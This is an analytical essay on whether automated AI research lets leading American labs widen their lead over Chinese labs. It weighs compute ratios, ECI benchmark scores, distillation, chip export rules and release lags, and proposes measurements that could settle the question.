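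Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the ratio between companies' total compute had hardly changed, and thought this was why the capability gap had hardly changed either. It had too little data on total compute to be sure. The difference in compute used for individual training runs had grown, though not dramatically. Those figures are a poor substitute for total compute because the best models don't always use the most compute.

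Even a modest change in the compute ratio would make the history of the lag hard to interpret. IFP's estimates of how compute affects capability imply that each doubling of the ratio adds about 3.25 months to the lag. A rise from 10 times to 16 times would add about two months, and a rise from 5 to 16 would add more than five. If the ratio did triple while the lag stayed the same, something else must have helped the followers by about that much. Distillation is an obvious candidate, since IFP credits it with 6.5 months.

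The ratio of total compute also moves gradually toward the ratio of new production. Suppose the United States has 16 times China's compute and expands it 2.5-fold in a year, while China adds 4% as much capacity. The ratio of total compute then rises to about 20.

China has avoided that outcome by using American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that they will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits, but their largest source of American chips is renting them abroad. A change in enforcement can therefore change the ratio quickly. If China lost access to half of its American chips, a 16-fold ratio would become 24-fold even if Chinese production stayed the same.

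The ratio between countries may also have changed differently from the ratio between the companies that train the best models. RAND explains that a country with fewer chips can still put enough of them into one flagship model but can't support as many leading companies, experiments and users. If China was concentrating its chips in fewer laboratories, we could learn little about research feedback from a constant national ratio.

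### Why the record cannot decide

The public record also leaves out the time leading companies spend using their models internally before release. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, while the public didn't get a model of similar ability, Fable 5, until June. A lag measured from Fable 5's release is three and a half months shorter than one measured from the start of internal use. Chinese companies also use their models before release, so the lag should be corrected by the difference between the American and Chinese release delays, but nobody outside those companies knows how long the Chinese delay is.

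Strong research automation is also very recent. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude still led almost none of the company's research in February 2026. Training runs take months, and it takes several more to see whether a follower catches up, so hardly any of the models in the record could reflect the full effect of automation.

Even if a moderate effect had begun, it probably wouldn't show up in the index. If automation had sped up American progress by 30% from its recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, starting in June 2026, and had done nothing for Chinese laboratories, the gap would have grown by about two points by December.

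Epoch AI's own revisions are larger than that. In an earlier edition of its data, Google's Gemini 3 Flash led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 8.3 points. After Epoch AI re-estimated the scores, the lead fell to 4.5 points. Neither model had changed, but the difference is equivalent to three months of frontier progress.

### What each position predicts

All three positions are consistent with a widening gap, so a widening gap alone cannot show which is correct. They imply different predictions about how the gap will change over time and what will happen to the leader's software.

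| Observation | The lead compounds | The lead levels off | Followers keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and lag as the frontier speeds up | Both keep growing, without slowing down | The gap's yearly growth factor shrinks and the lag settles | The gap grows in points but the lag stays constant |
| Compute needed for the same score | The leader needs an ever smaller fraction of what the follower needs | The fraction falls, then steadies | Both need about the same |
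| Distance between internal and released models | It grows as internal models speed up research | It grows no faster than the frontier's general pace | It stays short, or leaks make it unimportant |
| Share of compute given to automated research | It rises, and the extra research more than offsets harder problems | It rises, with shrinking gains | It rises on both sides, and results spread |
| Progress beyond what compute explains | The leader's keeps accelerating away from the follower's | The leader's rises, then loses its advantage | The follower's keeps up |
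| Follower loses access to the leader's models | The gap keeps widening | The gap widens to a new level | The gap widens by roughly what copying had contributed |
| Leader pauses its research | The software advantage it loses keeps growing after the restart | It recovers part of the lost advantage | The follower slows later because it has less to copy |

The capability gap can grow while followers' lag in time stays constant, so the two need to be measured separately. If both grew, followers would be failing to keep up, but the cause could be more chips, less copying or better automated research.

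### Efficiency at equal capability

Research feedback increases a leader's advantage in software efficiency, so the most direct test is to compare how much compute each side needs to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's data allow a rough version of this test for 2025. The table shows estimated compute in trillions of trillions of calculations.

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
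| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as China's Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only five points higher. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, so a 16-fold difference should add 18. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven times as efficient as the American model.

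This is evidence against a growing American software lead, but it's weak. If a Chinese developer trains on a stronger model's answers, the compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Chinese models may also do better on public benchmarks than on other work. Among the American models, Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored lower, so the choice of which American model to compare against can change the result by a factor of ten. Epoch AI considers its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and has no estimate for many other American models.

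A better comparison would use models trained without another company's outputs. ByteDance decided in July 2026 to stop distilling other companies' models, which makes its future releases especially useful for this comparison. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 will be harder to interpret. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Outside tests could confirm that claim, but they wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from Z.ai's own research.

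### Progress that extra chips do not explain

A related test subtracts the gains expected from compute growth from each side's progress. If American training compute still grows fourfold a year, as it did until 2023, the extra compute alone should add about nine ECI points a year. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year, which leaves roughly five for better software. If automation doubled the software contribution and compute growth stayed the same, the frontier would gain about 19 points a year.

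The Chinese estimate compares the updated DeepSeek-R1 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released eight months later. Kimi K2.5 used 45% more compute, which should add 2.4 points, but it scored six points higher. The remaining 3.6 points amount to about 5.4 a year. On this crude measure, Chinese software improved as fast as American software, which fits the view that followers keep pace. The agreement may be luck, since the Chinese figure comes from two models by different companies and the scores are uncertain by several points.

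The gap can also be measured between American companies, where distillation by Chinese rivals matters less. scaling01 found that Anthropic's models had gained about 18 ECI points a year and OpenAI's about 14. (Including an estimated score for Mythos Preview raises Anthropic's figure to 25.) If training compute grew in proportion to compute spending, which quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI, Anthropic's faster growth in compute would account for about two points of the four-point difference. Better automated research could explain the rest, but so could Anthropic's human researchers or the choice of models in the trend.

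By the same author's trends, the Chinese developer Z.ai is gaining about 16 points a year and Moonshot, also Chinese, about 14. Neither is falling behind OpenAI on that measure, but both are falling behind Anthropic, so whether the lead is growing depends partly on which company counts as the leader.

### Inside the laboratories

A longer delay between developing a model and releasing it would give the leader more time to use its best models for research before followers could learn from them. But the delay can also grow for other reasons, such as longer safety tests or legal uncertainty, and scaling01 suspects that both have delayed American releases. A longer delay is evidence of research feedback only if the company's internal models also improve faster.

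A rise in the share of compute used for automated research would also not be enough to show that this research is widening the gap. A laboratory might give AI agents more chips because they produce valuable discoveries, or because discoveries have become so hard that each takes far more attempts. OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than before, with internal coding inference up 100-fold, but progress at the frontier has stayed on its earlier trend.

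Chan and colleagues recommend tracking compute allocation, the number of researchers, and the capital share, which is the fraction of research spending that goes to capital such as computers rather than to people. Companies could report all three fairly easily. The case that AI had caused gains in software efficiency would be much stronger if efficiency and compute for automated research both rose quickly while the number of researchers stayed the same. Comparing countries would also require these figures from Chinese laboratories, whose models may already be useful for automated research. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, which make experiments run faster.

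### When a follower loses access

An abrupt loss of access should show how much a follower had gained from the leader. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension began, so it had already finished the model.

The measures of autumn 2026 are more promising. American companies made distillation harder, and on November 19 a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that the safeguards have delayed Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the US rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

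Both measures should lengthen the lag, though perhaps at different times. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards against distillation would probably affect some laboratories sooner, because distilled data helps most with updates to existing models. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Some data centre operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue their current services. Worse updates before then would suggest that distillation had mattered, while weaker or later flagship models during 2027 would suggest a shortage of compute.

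Differences between Chinese companies could also help identify the cause. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad than some of their rivals. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to run their models on Chinese chips. If the overseas restrictions are the main cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek as well as the American laboratories. If the loss of distillation matters more, ByteDance should suffer least, because it had already given up distillation.

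Companies will adapt, which weakens the test. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data. Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe. It has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

Release schedules can also distort the measured lag. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average lag could grow by three months if it switched from the first schedule to the second, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

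The release of a strong open-weight model would help show what drives the gap. If the leader's main advantage is having better AI models for doing research, followers that adopt the open model should speed up within months and the gap should narrow. If the number of copies doing research matters more, the leader should keep pulling ahead, because it can run more copies of the same model. Chinese laboratories already have good open models of their own, so only a model well ahead of those would be a clear test.

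### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused or restricted parts of its work on its most capable models in August and September 2026. Because it did so for safety reasons, the pauses may be a natural experiment, in which the cause of a change is unrelated to the result researchers want to study.

In the small model with constant exponents, a leader that pauses recovers some of its lost software advantage after the restart if feedback is weak, because the advantage moves back towards its long-run level. If feedback is strong enough for the lead to diverge, the loss grows, because each missing improvement would have helped to produce more. A follower that relies on copying should slow down some months after the leader does, when there are fewer new methods to copy.

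The pauses were probably too small for outsiders to see these patterns. Even if all the frontier American companies had stopped training for two weeks, they would have lost only about half an ECI point. But other companies kept training, and OpenAI moved much of the affected compute to other models. Followers learn mainly from released models, so a training pause that doesn't delay a release might not affect them. The safeguards against distillation and the new chip rule followed within months.

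OpenAI could learn much more from its own records. When it restricted research with Astra in August, it kept its staff and chips but had less use of its newest models. Any drop in useful results from the same experiment compute would roughly measure what those models had contributed, and little change would mean they weren't yet adding much. OpenAI would have to compare similar projects, since some teams lost more access than others and the safety work took up researchers' time.

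### Results that would settle the dispute

Strong evidence for the mechanism would be a software advantage that grows for several years while the compute ratio stays fixed. The advantage should also appear on private tests, and its yearly growth factor should not shrink. It should grow fastest at laboratories that use automated research the most, and their progress should slow if they lose access to their best models. A few years of widening would support only the weaker claim that automation enlarges a lead, because a lead that later levels off would look much the same at first.

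Compounding would look doubtful if leaders automated most of their research and kept their best models private for long periods, but still gained no software advantage over a follower that didn't distil their models. It would also look doubtful if the lag grew no more than the change in compute alone would predict. By IFP's conversion, doubling the compute ratio would lengthen a six-month lag to just over nine months, even without automated research.

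First place on a benchmark is weak evidence about either side's research. NDTV reported that Kimi K3 reached the top of one coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, but the model was still months behind on the ECI. The share of a company's code that AI writes is also weak evidence, because it describes how one company works. It can rise to 80% without faster progress, and rivals may be using AI just as much.

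### The most useful measurement

The most helpful evidence would be a yearly measurement of how much compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed score on a private test without training on another company's models. A leader and a follower would each train models with their current methods, at several sizes because some methods work better at scale. The follower's compute requirement divided by the leader's is the software ratio in the small model. If that ratio rose while relative compute stayed the same, the leader's software advantage would be growing.

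To find out whether AI was responsible, the laboratories would also have to report how much compute they gave to experiments and how much to automated researchers. The leader's advantage might instead have come from human researchers who had more chips for experiments. Comparing how fast the ratio grew before and after laboratories automated more of their research would help to separate the two explanations.

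OpenAI or Anthropic could publish the leader's figures, and ByteDance would be a good choice for the follower because it has stopped distilling. The companies could release only the yearly change in compute and keep their methods secret. The UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart could hold the private test and check the results.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Those totals would help measure the overall pace of automation, but they would hide the difference between leaders and followers. To help answer this question, governments would have to publish separate figures for the two groups.
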